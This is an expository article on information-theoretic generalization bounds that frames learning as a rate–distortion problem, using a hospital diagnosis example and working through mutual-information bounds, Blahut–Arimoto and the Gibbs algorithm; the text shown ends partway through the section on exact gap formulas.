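# Minimizing mutual information under a risk constraint: learning as a rate–distortion problem

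## Risk, mutual information and lossy compression

Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule that a computer has learned from examples works on new ones. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, studies how many bits it takes to describe or transmit something. The two fields are linked by what information theorists call a channel, a process, possibly random, that turns an input into an output. In *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, Xu and Raginsky treat a learning algorithm as a channel whose input is a set of training data and whose output is a hypothesis. This lets us ask how much information passes through the channel, and how little would be enough.

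### Learning from examples

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) uses the example of a hospital that wants to predict a disease from medical records. Each example is a record labelled ill or healthy, and the training data S consist of n examples drawn independently from one distribution μ over patients. A learner is a possibly randomized rule that turns S into a hypothesis W, which here is a procedure for labelling any record. P(W|S) denotes the probability with which the learner outputs each hypothesis, given the data. A deterministic learner puts all of that probability on a single hypothesis.

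A loss function ℓ(w, z) scores hypothesis w on example z. In the hospital it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Averaging the loss in two different ways gives two different quantities:

- The population risk L_μ(w) is the expected loss of w on a fresh example from μ.
- The training error L_S(w) is the average loss of w on the n examples in S.

The hospital cares about the population risk but can compute only the training error, because nobody knows μ. The generalization gap is the difference L_μ(W) − L_S(W), averaged over the data and over the learner's own randomness. Rearranging that definition, and averaging every term in the same way, gives

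population risk = training error + generalization gap.

This is an identity, so it holds for every learner and by itself gives no reason to prefer one over another, but it does separate two ways of failing. The excess risk measures how far a learner falls short of what was possible. It is the population risk minus the lowest population risk that any allowed hypothesis attains. If the best allowed hypothesis mislabels 8% of patients, a learner whose hypothesis mislabels 10% has an excess risk of 2 percentage points.

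Now suppose that half of all patients are ill and that no two patients have identical records. One learner ignores its data and always outputs the rule "healthy". Its average training error and its population risk are both 1/2, so its gap is zero. Another learner stores the whole training set and outputs a lookup table that gives the stored label for any record it contains and "healthy" for any other. Its training error is zero, but a new patient is never in the table, so its population risk is again 1/2 and its gap is 1/2. The two learners are equally useless to the hospital, but in the identity the first learner's risk is all training error and the second's is all gap. The first learner's zero gap means only that, on average, it does as badly on its training data as on new patients.

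A sensible learner falls between these extremes. It might pick one blood marker and use the data to choose a threshold, ending with a training error of 9% and a population risk of 11%. The 2-point gap arises because the threshold has adapted slightly to chance features of this sample. A more flexible learner could reduce the training error below 9%, but this would usually widen the gap. Xu and Raginsky note that, in general, no learner can minimize both the training error and the gap at once.

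All of this assumes that new patients come from the same distribution as the old ones. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that people in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level. A rule learned from one group may therefore fail on the other, even with no generalization gap in the sense used here.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. For a discrete random variable X with probabilities p(x),

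H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2, and one bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 30% of the time has about 0.88 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Entropy is also the limit of compression without errors, since Shannon showed that the shortest average description of X is within one bit of H(X). The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

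The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)].

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average number of extra nats needed to describe draws from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it depends on their order. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues illustrate this with dice. Let P be a fair die and let Q be a die that lands only on even numbers, each equally often. Then KL(Q‖P) = ln 2, since every even face is twice as likely under Q as under P. But KL(P‖Q) is infinite, because a single 3 rules out Q, and a code designed for Q need not have a codeword for 3.

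Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from seeing another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Equivalently, the mutual information between X and Y is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is symmetric in X and Y and is zero only when they are independent. A friend who watches a fair coin and misreports one flip in ten, at random, conveys 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per flip.

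In the hospital example, the learner that ignores its data has I(S;W) = 0. For the learner that stores everything, W determines S, so I(S;W) = H(S), the largest possible value. Learners with higher I(S;W) have larger gaps in this example, and Xu and Raginsky proved a general upper bound on the gap in terms of I(S;W).

We also need the data-processing inequality: if a learner produces W from S, and someone then produces Ŵ from W without using S again, then I(S;Ŵ) ≤ I(S;W). For example, rounding a learned weight to two decimal places can remove information about the training data but cannot add any. Bu, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Understanding of Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression*, apply the inequality to neural networks compressed after training. They add that I(S;Ŵ) cannot exceed I(W;Ŵ) either, because any information about the data in the compressed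 network must pass through both training and compression.

### Shannon's rate–distortion function

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* described the basic problem of communication as reproducing a message "either exactly or approximately". Rate–distortion theory, which he made precise in 1959, deals with the approximate case. It is the theory behind lossy compression, which can make a photograph or song file smaller by discarding some detail.

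A source emits a symbol X and the receiver ends up with a reproduction X̂. A distortion function d(x, x̂) sets a cost for putting x̂ in place of x. For bits the usual choice is Hamming distortion, which is 0 for a correct bit and 1 for a wrong one, so that average distortion is simply the fraction of wrong bits. The rate–distortion function is

R(D) = the minimum of I(X;X̂) over all channels P(x̂|x) with average distortion at most D.

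Shannon's coding theorem gives the reason for minimizing mutual information. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, concede that their first calculations with this formula, which come before the theorem, "may seem entirely unmotivated". An encoder maps a block of m source symbols to one of M index numbers, and a decoder maps the index back to a block of reproductions. The rate of the code is (log M)/m, the number of bits (or nats) it uses per symbol. For independent draws from a fixed source and a bounded distortion function, the theorem states that at any rate above R(D) there are codes whose average distortion is arbitrarily close to D if the blocks are long enough. At rates below R(D), no code of any length achieves average distortion D.

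The impossibility half of the proof starts by counting outputs. A code with rate R, in bits, has at most 2^(mR) outputs, so an output carries at most mR bits about the block. Because the source symbols are independent, the information about the block is at least the sum of the information about each symbol. Each term of the sum is at least the rate–distortion function at that symbol's distortion, so the sum is at least m·R(D) by the convexity of R(D).

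Cover and Thomas prove the other half with a random codebook. They take the channel that attains the minimum and draw 2^(mR) codewords from its output distribution. The probability that any one codeword represents a given source block with distortion near D is roughly 2^(−m·I), where I is the channel's mutual information. If R is larger than I, the codebook has exponentially more codewords than are needed to find a suitable one, so the probability that none is suitable goes to zero as the blocks grow.

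R(D) never increases with D, because a looser limit admits every channel that a tighter one does. It is also convex. Suppose we use the best channel for distortion D₁ half the time and the best channel for D₂ the other half, without revealing which is in use. The average distortion is then halfway between D₁ and D₂, and the mutual information is at most halfway between the two rates, because mutual information is a convex function of the channel. So the curve at the midpoint lies on or below the straight line between the two points. Slides from the Chinese University of Hong Kong derive the same shape by time-sharing, which uses one code for part of the message and another for the rest. Because of this shape, the first errors a user tolerates save the most bits.

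### The fair coin

For a fair coin with Hamming distortion the minimum has a closed form, and the derivation takes a few lines. Let Z be 1 when the reproduction is wrong and 0 when it is right. Someone who has seen X̂ and also learns Z can work out X, so the uncertainty about X given X̂ is the same as the uncertainty about Z given X̂. Hence

I(X;X̂) = ln 2 − H(Z|X̂) ≥ ln 2 − H(Z) ≥ ln 2 − h(D),

where h(D) = −D ln D − (1−D) ln(1−D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. The first inequality holds because seeing X̂ cannot increase uncertainty about Z on average. The second holds because an error rate of at most D, with D no larger than 1/2, allows an entropy of at most h(D). Both become equalities if the channel flips each bit with probability D, independently of everything else. So

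R(D) = ln 2 − h(D) for D up to 1/2, and zero beyond.

| Tolerated share of wrong flips, D | R(D) in nats | R(D) in bits | Steepness of the curve, ln((1−D)/D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.05 | 0.495 | 0.71 | 2.94 |
| 0.11 | 0.347 | 0.50 | 2.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.131 | 0.19 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Allowing 11% of coin flips to be wrong halves the number of bits needed per flip, from 1 to about 0.5. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* compares ways of compressing 100 flips into 50 bits. The obvious method, storing half the flips and guessing the rest, gets 25% of all the flips wrong on average, compared with 11% under the formula.

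The improvement depends on encoding many flips together. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, works through blocks of two flips encoded in one bit. Keeping the first flip and discarding the second leaves 25% errors. No other one-bit code for two flips does better, because two codewords can exactly match at most two of the four possible blocks, and each of the others has at least one of its two flips wrong. Long blocks would need only 0.19 bits per flip for the same error rate, instead of 0.5. Similarly, for a coin with 30% heads, the best code that sends three flips in two bits makes 8.1% errors at 0.67 bits per flip, while the long-block limit is 0.475. For biased coins, this gap shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the block length.

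Long blocks help with continuous sources too. For a normally distributed number with variance σ² and squared error as the distortion, Cover and Thomas derive R(D) = ½ ln(σ²/D), so each extra bit cuts the attainable error to a quarter. Using one bit to record only the sign of a single number leaves an error of 0.36σ². Coding long blocks at one bit per number can reduce that to 0.25σ², even when the numbers are independent.

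### The price of distortion

Instead of setting a limit D, one can charge for distortion and minimize

I(X;X̂) + β × (average distortion).

The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, which replaces the constraint on distortion with a weighted penalty. At the solution, β equals minus the slope of R(D), which for the coin is given in the last column of the table. At D = 0.11, β is about 2.09 nats per unit of distortion, so relaxing the limit from 11% to 12% lowers the rate by about 0.02 nats per flip. Relaxing it from 1% to 2% lowers the rate by twice as much. Because the curve is convex, raising β from zero traces it from low rate and high distortion to high rate and low distortion.

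The price also determines the form of the best channel. Cover and Thomas differentiate the priced objective and find that

P(x̂|x) is proportional to Q(x̂) × exp(−β d(x, x̂)),

where Q is the overall distribution of reproductions that the channel itself produces. Every candidate starts with its weight under Q and loses weight exponentially with its distortion. In the coin's case Q is 1/2 for each face, and the formula gives a wrong flip with probability 1/(1 + e^β). For most sources Q has no closed form, since it depends on the channel and the channel depends on it. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds it by alternation: compute the channel from the current Q, recompute Q from that channel, and repeat. In Krishnamachari's runs with the 30% coin, this typically settled to machine precision within 20 to 50 rounds.

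These definitions require only a random input, a set of possible outputs and a distortion for each pair, so the reproduction need not resemble the source. The source can therefore be a training set, the reproduction a hypothesis and the distortion a risk. Xu and Raginsky consider the learner that minimizes training error plus I(S;W)/β, which is the weighted objective above divided by β, with the data set in place of the coin flip. The analogy with compression is imperfect. A receiver wants the original message back, while the hospital has no use for a copy of its old records. A learner also usually gets one data set rather than a long block of them, so the coding theorem does not by itself make I(S;W) a coding rate. The distortion could be either the training error, which the learner can compute, or the error on new patients, which is the one that matters to them. The next questions are which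 learner minimizes the objective and whether that learner is worth using.

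## The case for learning with little information

The rate–distortion problem matters for learning only if there is a reason to want I(S;W) to be small, and that reason came from statistics. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) imagine two data scientists, Alice and Bob, who study weight loss in 1,000 people. They have each person's weight at three times and the activity of 2,000 genes. Alice decides in advance to look at the weight change between the first and third times, computes its correlation with every gene, and reports the largest. Bob plots the data first. He notices that average gene activity jumps between the second and third times, so he chooses that interval, drops the half of the genes that are always nearly inactive, and reports the largest of the remaining 1,000 correlations.

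Both reported correlations will probably shrink in a new study, because a gene can reach the top of the list partly by luck. Statisticians have standard corrections for Alice's procedure but none that fits Bob's, since each of his steps depended on what he had just seen.

### Bias from choosing after looking

Let φ₁, …, φ_m be the results of all the analyses that the analyst might report, and let μ_i be the average of φ_i over many repetitions of the study. The analyst looks at the data and reports result number T. The bias is the average of φ_T − μ_T. Russo and Zou prove that

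|bias| ≤ σ√(2 I(T;φ)),

where σ measures the noise in each result and I(T;φ), which they call information usage, is the mutual information between the choice and the whole list of results.

An analyst who fixes T in advance has zero information usage and zero bias. At the other extreme, suppose that all m results are independent normal noise with standard deviation σ and the analyst reports the largest. Every index is equally likely to have the largest result, so the information is ln m and the bound is σ√(2 ln m), or 3.9σ for 2,000 genes. The true bias approaches this bound as m grows, so the inequality cannot be tightened in general.

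The same rule can produce much less bias on other data. In one simulation, Russo and Zou set the true mean of one result out of 1,000 to between one and four standard deviations and left the rest at zero. As that mean rose, both the entropy of the choice and the bias fell. When the signal is strong, the analyst chooses the same result from almost any sample, so the choice carries little information about the noise.

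Bob's kind of filtering can also be harmless. For normally distributed measurements, the sample mean and the sample variance are independent. If an analyst uses the variances to pick a gene and then reports its mean, the reported mean is unbiased, even though the choice depends heavily on the data. The choice can cause bias only through the information it contains about the noise in the reported numbers.

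### The mutual-information bound

A learner does on a larger scale what Alice does. The "results" are the training errors of all the hypotheses, and the learner looks at the data before it settles on one. The bias in the training error of the chosen hypothesis is then the generalization gap with its sign reversed. Xu and Raginsky extended the argument to infinitely many hypotheses and restated it in terms of I(S;W):

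|generalization gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n).

The theorem requires the loss of every fixed hypothesis on a random example to be σ-subgaussian. A random number U is σ-subgaussian if

ln E[exp(λ(U − E[U]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real λ.

A normal variable with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, so the condition amounts to tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. A loss that lies between a and b is (b − a)/2-subgaussian whatever the data distribution. For a loss between 0 and 1, σ is therefore 1/2 and the bound becomes √(I(S;W)/(2n)).

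The proof rests on a formula of Donsker and Varadhan for the KL divergence, of which we need only one direction. For any distributions P and Q and any function F for which the right-hand side makes sense,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[F] − ln E_Q[exp(F)].

To see why, let Q_F be Q multiplied by exp(F) and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. Expanding the definition of KL(P‖Q_F) gives the left-hand side minus the right-hand side, and a KL divergence is never negative.

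Let P be the joint distribution of S and W, and let Q be the distribution they would have if they were independent, as when W comes from a learner trained on some other data set. Then KL(P‖Q) is I(S;W). Let F be λ times the difference between the population risk of W and its training error on S. The average of F under P is then λ times the generalization gap.

Under Q, the data set S had no influence on W. For any fixed hypothesis w, the training error is then an average of n independent losses whose mean is the population risk of w. Each example contributes at most (λ/n)²σ²/2 to the logarithm, so all n together contribute at most λ²σ²/(2n). This holds for every w and therefore also after averaging over them. Putting the pieces together,

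I(S;W) ≥ λ × gap − λ²σ²/(2n) for every λ.

The right-hand side is largest at λ = n × gap/σ², where it equals n × gap²/(2σ²). Solving for the gap gives the theorem.

For example, if the loss is between 0 and 1, I(S;W) = 50 nats (about 72 bits) and n = 10,000 examples, the gap is at most √(50/20,000) = 0.05. A learner with an average training error of 9% then has an average population risk of at most 14%. Halving the bound requires either a quarter of the information or four times the data.

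### Information as a surrogate for the gap

A surrogate objective is a quantity that one minimizes in place of the one really wanted. The hospital wants low population risk, and for a loss between 0 and 1 the theorem gives

population risk ≤ training error + √(I(S;W)/(2n)),

with averages throughout. The hospital can measure the first term. It cannot measure the second exactly, because I(S;W) depends on the unknown distribution μ, but it can keep it small by design. A learner that chooses from a list of k hypotheses has I(S;W) ≤ H(W) ≤ ln k. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 patients, that limits the gap to 1.9 percentage points.

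Adding noise is another way to limit information. Russo and Zou consider an analyst who asks k questions of a data set, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. The information that the answers reveal about the data adds up. With exact answers, the error can grow to the order of σ√(k/n). With normally distributed results and a suitable, slowly growing amount of noise in the answers, it stays on the order of σk^(1/4)/√n. The noise raises the number of questions that the data can answer accurately from about n to about n², regardless of how the analyst chooses them. Penalizing a learner for information in a similar way leads to the Gibbs algorithm, which the next section derives.

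Older bounds on the gap use the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Rules that classify a patient as ill when one blood marker exceeds a threshold have VC dimension 1, because no such rule can classify the lower of two readings as ill and the higher as healthy. The VC dimension depends only on the class, whereas I(S;W) varies with the population of patients and the method of choosing a rule from the class.

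The difference can be large. Suppose one of the hospital's 1,000 rules is so much better than the others that the learner picks it for 99% of samples and picks the other 999 equally often for the remaining 1%. The entropy of W is then about 0.125 nats instead of 6.9, and the bound on the gap falls from 1.9 points to 0.25, even though the list of rules, and hence its VC dimension, has not changed.

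A small VC dimension also limits information, in a suitable sense. Russo and Zou hold the n training inputs fixed and treat only their labels as random. For a class of VC dimension d ≤ n, the predictions on those inputs then carry at most d ln(en/d) nats about the labels, which is 79 nats when d = 10 and n = 10,000. The resulting bound applies to new labels for the same patients, not to new patients. Xu and Raginsky handle new patients by splitting the data. They use the first half to pick one classifier for each distinct way the class can label those patients, and the learner then chooses among these classifiers by their error on the second half. The excess risk is at most a constant times √(d ln n/n), close to the best classical rate. This argument needs the split because I(S;W) can be large even for thresholds, as a later section shows.

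The theorem guarantees a small gap when the information is small, but the gap can also be small when the information is large. Russo and Zou give the example of an analyst who uses the value of φ₁ to decide which of the other results to report. If φ₁ is independent of the others, the choice can carry ln(m − 1) nats without causing any bias. A learner that minimizes I(S;W) may therefore give up useful information that would not have widened the gap.

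### The largest gap a budget allows

How much of the square-root bound is slack? Masiha, Gohari and Yassaee (2022), in *Supermodular f-divergences and bounds on lossy compression and generalization error*, answer by asking for the largest gap that any learner can have if I(S;W) is at most R. They observe that this is a rate–distortion problem. The source is the data set, the reproduction is the hypothesis, and the distortion is

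training error of w on s − population risk of w.

This distortion can be negative, which the theory permits. Its average is minus the generalization gap, so at rate R the learner with the largest gap has the lowest average distortion. The largest gap is therefore minus the distortion–rate function, which is the inverse of the rate–distortion function and gives the lowest average distortion possible at a given rate. This result doesn't require a subgaussian condition. With that condition, the square-root bound follows as an explicit estimate of the distortion–rate function.

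A data set of 10,000 records is far too large a source symbol for direct computation, but the problem reduces to a single example. The gap is an average over the n examples of the difference between the population risk and the loss on that example. As in the proof that no code beats R(D), the information about the separate examples adds up to at most I(S;W), and an uneven split of that budget cannot beat an even one. Hence

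gap ≤ G(I(S;W)/n),

where G(r) is the largest gap for one example and r nats. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute G.

We can solve the fair-coin case by hand. Suppose each patient's label is a fair coin flip and the only two hypotheses are "everyone is ill" and "everyone is healthy". Both have a population risk of 1/2, so G(r) is 1/2 minus the coin's distortion at rate r.

| Information per example, nats | Largest gap, G | Square-root bound |
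|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.256 |
| 0.347 | 0.390 | 0.417 |
| 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.589 |

The first row is the earlier example of 50 nats and 10,000 examples, where the refinement makes almost no difference. It helps more when the information per example is large, or when the loss varies less than the subgaussian constant allows. If every allowed rule mislabelled exactly 1% of patients, the same 0.005 nats per example would limit the gap to about 0.8 percentage points instead of 5.

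The drawback of this precision is that G depends on the unknown distribution μ. Taking the worst case over all distributions that satisfy the subgaussian condition removes this dependence. Masiha and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is never worse than the square-root bound, and they find it strictly better in two small examples with binary data.

For unbounded losses, an information budget alone may not limit the gap. Masiha and colleagues consider a learner that estimates the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution by averaging n draws, with squared distance as the loss. Its gap is exactly 2σ²d/n, where σ² here is the variance of each coordinate. But G is infinite, because another learner with very little information could still have an enormous gap if it placed its estimate extremely far away. They add a second constraint, on the average squared distance between the estimate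 and the true mean. When this distance and the information about each draw are set to the averaging learner's values, the bound is exactly 2σ²d/n. A square-root bound based on the same information about each draw shrinks only as 1/√n.

### Information as description length

Occam's razor is an older argument for simple hypotheses. If a binary code for hypotheses is fixed before seeing any data, and the learner's output takes b bits on average, then H(W) is at most b bits, so I(S;W) is at most b ln 2 nats and the gap for a loss between 0 and 1 is at most √(b ln 2/(2n)). Blumer and colleagues proved in 1987 that a learner succeeds if it always fits its data perfectly with a hypothesis whose code length grows more slowly than the number of examples. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learners that Use Little Information* that such a learner reveals no more bits about its data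 than its code uses, so their own theorem on information extends the Occam bound.

The mutual information between the data and the hypothesis can be far smaller than the hypothesis's code length. A learner that ignores its data and picks a million 32-bit weights at random outputs 32 million bits that carry no information about the data. A less extreme learner might fit the weights and then add noise to them. Does the resulting hypothesis still have a short description in some sense?

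Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, show that there is. Suppose that a sender has the data S and a receiver must end up with a hypothesis drawn from P(W|S). The two share a supply of random numbers generated without reference to S. The message needs at least I(S;W) bits on average, and Li and El Gamal give a method that needs at most

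I + log₂(I + 1) + 5 bits, where I = I(S;W) in bits.

The shared random numbers supply a list of candidate hypotheses, drawn from the learner's overall output distribution P(W), and an increasing sequence of random arrival times. The sender divides each candidate's time by P(W|S)/P(W), the factor by which the data make that candidate more likely, and picks the candidate with the smallest result. The chosen candidate follows the learner's distribution P(W|S) exactly. A candidate far down the list can be picked only if the data make it much more likely. The sender transmits the chosen candidate's position in the list. The logarithm of that position averages at most about I plus a constant, and the extra log₂(I + 1) bits are needed to encode a whole number that has no upper limit.

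For the learner with 50 nats, or 72 bits, this method needs at most 83 bits. *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (Li, 2026) lowers this bound to about 80 bits. It also gives the best possible constant, for large I, in any bound of this kind that depends only on I.

These results largely remove the earlier doubt about whether I(S;W) is a coding rate when a learner gets only one data set. Li and El Gamal also show, this time without shared randomness, that a single draw from any source can be coded with average distortion at most D using no more than R(D) + log₂(R(D) + 1) + 6 bits on average. That draw can be a whole training set. But these results don't provide a way to shrink a model file, because both parties must know P(W), which depends on the unknown distribution of the data.

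### Rare failures

The results so far are averages over training sets, but the hospital will train on only one. The average gap could be small only because large positive and negative gaps cancel. Xu and Raginsky rule this out by showing that the average absolute gap is at most √(2σ²(I(S;W) + ln 2)/n). In the running example, this bound is still about 0.05.

A more serious possibility is that the gap is tiny for most training sets and very large for a few. Bassily and colleagues bound the probability of a gap larger than ε by a constant times I(S;W)/(nε²), so n of order I(S;W)/(ε²δ) is enough to keep that probability below δ. For classes of finite VC dimension, the required n grows only with ln(1/δ). Reducing the allowed chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the sample size required by the mutual information bound by ten, but adds only a modest amount to the one required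 by the VC bound.

Bassily and colleagues also show that the factor 1/δ is necessary. They construct a learner that gets m examples and reveals a number of bits about them that does not grow with m, yet has a true error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/m. Every point in its large finite domain has the label 1. The construction uses roughly 2^m/m subsets, each covering at most half of the domain, chosen so that a random sample lies entirely inside at least one of them with probability between 1/m and 4/m. When that happens, the learner outputs the classifier that gives 1 inside the first such subset and 0 everywhere else. Otherwise it outputs the correct classifier, which gives 1 everywhere.

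This learner's training error is always zero. On a bad sample, the choice of subset reveals up to about m bits, but a bad sample occurs with probability at most about 4/m, so the average information revealed is bounded by a constant. The average gap is of order 1/m, which agrees with the theorem. Because mutual information averages over samples, a rare, large leak can count as much as a frequent, small one.

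To test one fixed rule to within 10 percentage points with 99% confidence, the usual formula requires 265 patients. For a learner with I(S;W) = 50 nats, the corresponding guarantee of Xu and Raginsky requires about a million. The number of patients their bound requires grows logarithmically in 1/δ only if I(S;W) is no larger than about δ ln(2/δ), which is 0.05 nats at this confidence level.

Stricter measures of information avoid the problem. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing W can improve anyone's chance of guessing some feature of S. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) compares bounds based on many such measures. With 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, 50 nats of mutual information limit the probability of a gap above 0.1 only to about one in four, while 50 nats of maximal leakage limit it to less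 than 10⁻⁶⁴. For the learner that Bassily and colleagues constructed, the maximal leakage is close to m bits, because it depends on how many hypotheses the learner might output, not how often each appears.

PAC-Bayesian bounds, a name that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues credit to McAllester, offer another solution. They replace I(S;W) with the KL divergence between the learner's distribution over hypotheses, given the observed training set, and a reference distribution fixed in advance. The bound then depends on the probability of failure only through its logarithm. If the reference distribution puts most of its weight on the correct classifier, the divergence for the constructed learner is small on ordinary samples and large on bad ones, so a user would see a warning that is lost when I(S;W) averages over samples.

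## Training error as the distortion: the Gibbs algorithm

The bounds in the last section hold for every learner, so they do not pick one out. To do that, we can set a limit D on the average training error and look for the learner that meets it with the least information:

R(D) = the minimum of I(S;W) over all learners P(W|S) with average training error at most D.

This is Shannon's rate–distortion problem with new names for its parts.

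| Lossy compression | Learning |
|---|---|
| Source symbol x | Training set s, all n examples together |
| Distribution of the source | n independent draws from μ |
| Reproduction x̂ | Hypothesis w |
| Distortion d(x, x̂) | Training error L_s(w) |
| Rate I(X;X̂) | Information I(S;W) |
| Steepness of the curve, β | Nats paid per unit of training error removed |

The match is exact because the training error depends only on s and w, as a distortion must. Rate–distortion theory therefore applies, so R(D) is convex and never increases, and minimizing training error + I(S;W)/β for different values of β traces the curve.

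The lowest possible D is the average training error of empirical risk minimization, which always picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on its data. R(D) falls to zero once D reaches the lowest population risk of any allowed hypothesis, because a learner can output that hypothesis every time without looking at S. The average training error of a fixed hypothesis equals its population risk.

If the hospital's best rule mislabels 8% of patients, the curve is above zero only where the training error is below 8%. But no learner has a population risk below 8%, so everything the optimal learner gains from its data is overfitting. This happens because the minimization takes μ as given, and anyone who knew μ could choose the best rule without any patient data.

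### One coin flip as a training set

The fair-coin example from the last section, where the only rules are "everyone is ill" and "everyone is healthy", shows this in its purest form. Suppose that the hospital has a single record. The training error is then 0 if the chosen rule matches the one label and 1 if it doesn't. That is Hamming distortion for one flip, so the curve is the coin's:

R(D) = ln 2 − h(D) for D up to 1/2.

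The optimal learner picks the matching rule with probability 1 − D. The population risk is 1/2 for every rule, so the generalization gap is 1/2 − D. At D = 0.11, the mutual information is 0.347 nats and the gap is 0.39, close to the square-root bound of 0.42.

The information estimates the gap well here, but it can still mislead when used as a penalty. The objective training error + I(S;W)/β has its minimum at D = 1/(1 + e^β), which is below 1/2 for every positive β, so minimizing it always leads to some overfitting. Training error plus the square-root bound has its minimum at D = 1/2, where the learner correctly ignores the coin.

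A training set of one patient is an extreme case. With 10,000 patients and the same two rules, a learner that goes with the majority reveals roughly ln 2 nats about the training set, but its training error still averages 0.496 and its gap only 0.004.

### The form of the optimal learner

The optimal learner has the exponential form that Cover and Thomas found for the best channel. We can derive it from an identity for the KL divergence, which will be useful again. For any distribution Q over hypotheses,

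average KL(P(W|S)‖Q) = I(S;W) + KL(P(W)‖Q),

where P(W) is the learner's overall output distribution and the average is over training sets. To prove it, split ln[P(w|s)/Q(w)] into ln[P(w|s)/P(w)] + ln[P(w)/Q(w)] and average each part.

Since a KL divergence is never negative, I(S;W) is the smallest value that the left-hand side can take, and it takes that value when Q = P(W). We can therefore minimize

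training error + (1/β) × average KL(P(W|S)‖Q)

over the learner and Q together, and get the same answer as before.

First hold Q fixed and consider one training set s. Let G_s be the distribution that gives hypothesis w a probability of Q(w) exp(−β L_s(w))/Z_s, where Z_s makes the probabilities sum to one. Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, use the fact that for any distribution P over hypotheses,

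average training error under P + KL(P‖Q)/β = KL(P‖G_s)/β − (ln Z_s)/β.

Only KL(P‖G_s) on the right depends on P, and it is zero when P = G_s, so the best learner draws its hypothesis from G_s. Now hold the learner fixed instead. By the earlier identity, the best Q is the learner's own output distribution. At the optimum both conditions hold at once:

P(w|s) is proportional to P(w) × exp(−β × training error of w on s),

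where P(w) is the average of P(w|s) over all training sets.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm alternates between these two steps. Neither step can raise the objective, and *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) cites a proof that the algorithm converges to the minimum.

For example, suppose that 70% of patients are ill, the hospital again has one record and two rules, and β = 2. If each rule starts with a weight of 1/2, the learner outputs "everyone is healthy" with probability 0.881 after seeing a healthy patient and 0.119 after seeing an ill one. The average probability is 0.3 × 0.881 + 0.7 × 0.119 = 0.348, which becomes the new weight on "everyone is healthy". The next two rounds give weights of 0.286 and 0.260, and the limit is 0.237. If β is below ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, the weight shrinks to zero and the learner always outputs "everyone is ill".

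### A prior in place of the unknown distribution

The averaging step in that example used the numbers 0.7 and 0.3, which the hospital doesn't know. In general, P(w) depends on every training set the hospital might have collected and on the probability of each under μ, so no learner can run Blahut–Arimoto on its own problem.

Xu and Raginsky get around this by choosing Q in advance and never updating it. Such a Q is called a prior. The objective with a fixed Q is at least as large as the original one, because average KL(P(W|S)‖Q) is at least I(S;W). It also splits into a separate problem for each training set, so the hospital needs only the data it has. The solution is the distribution G_s from above:

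P(w|s) is proportional to Q(w) × exp(−β × training error of w on s).

This is the Gibbs algorithm. The formula comes from statistical mechanics, where 1/β is a temperature. At β = 0 the learner ignores the data and draws from the prior, and as β grows it approaches empirical risk minimization.

With the 70% coin and β = 2, the price of not knowing μ is visible:

| Learner | Training error | I(S;W), nats | Population risk |
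|---|---|---|---|
| Always "everyone is ill" | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Exact rate–distortion solution | 0.119 | 0.246 | 0.395 |
| Gibbs algorithm, equal prior weights | 0.119 | 0.281 | 0.439 |

The Gibbs algorithm fits the one record equally well, but it uses more information and does worse on new patients.

The difference between the KL penalty and I(S;W) can be much larger than this. For the learner in the last section that picks the same one of 1,000 rules for 99% of samples, I(S;W) is only about 0.125 nats. But if the prior weights all the rules equally, the KL penalty is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats for any learner that outputs a single rule for each sample. Nearly all of this learner's penalty is KL(P(W)‖Q), which measures how far its overall output distribution P(W) is from the prior Q. A prior concentrated on the favoured rule would remove most of it. Banerjee and Montúfar call P(W) the "oracle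 prior" because it reduces the average penalty to I(S;W) but is available only to someone who knows μ.

With a fixed prior, a Gibbs learner can use the data to lower its population risk. If the prior gives equal weight to 1,000 rules, the learner starts out favouring none of them. As β rises, it moves weight towards rules with few training errors, and with 10,000 patients those are mostly rules with low population risk. On the exact curve, population risk never falls as the learner learns, because the zero-information learner already outputs the best rule.

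### Exact formulas for the gap

For most learners the gap is known only through bounds. The Gibbs algorithm is an exception, as Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information*:

gap = [I(S;W) + L(S;W)]/β.

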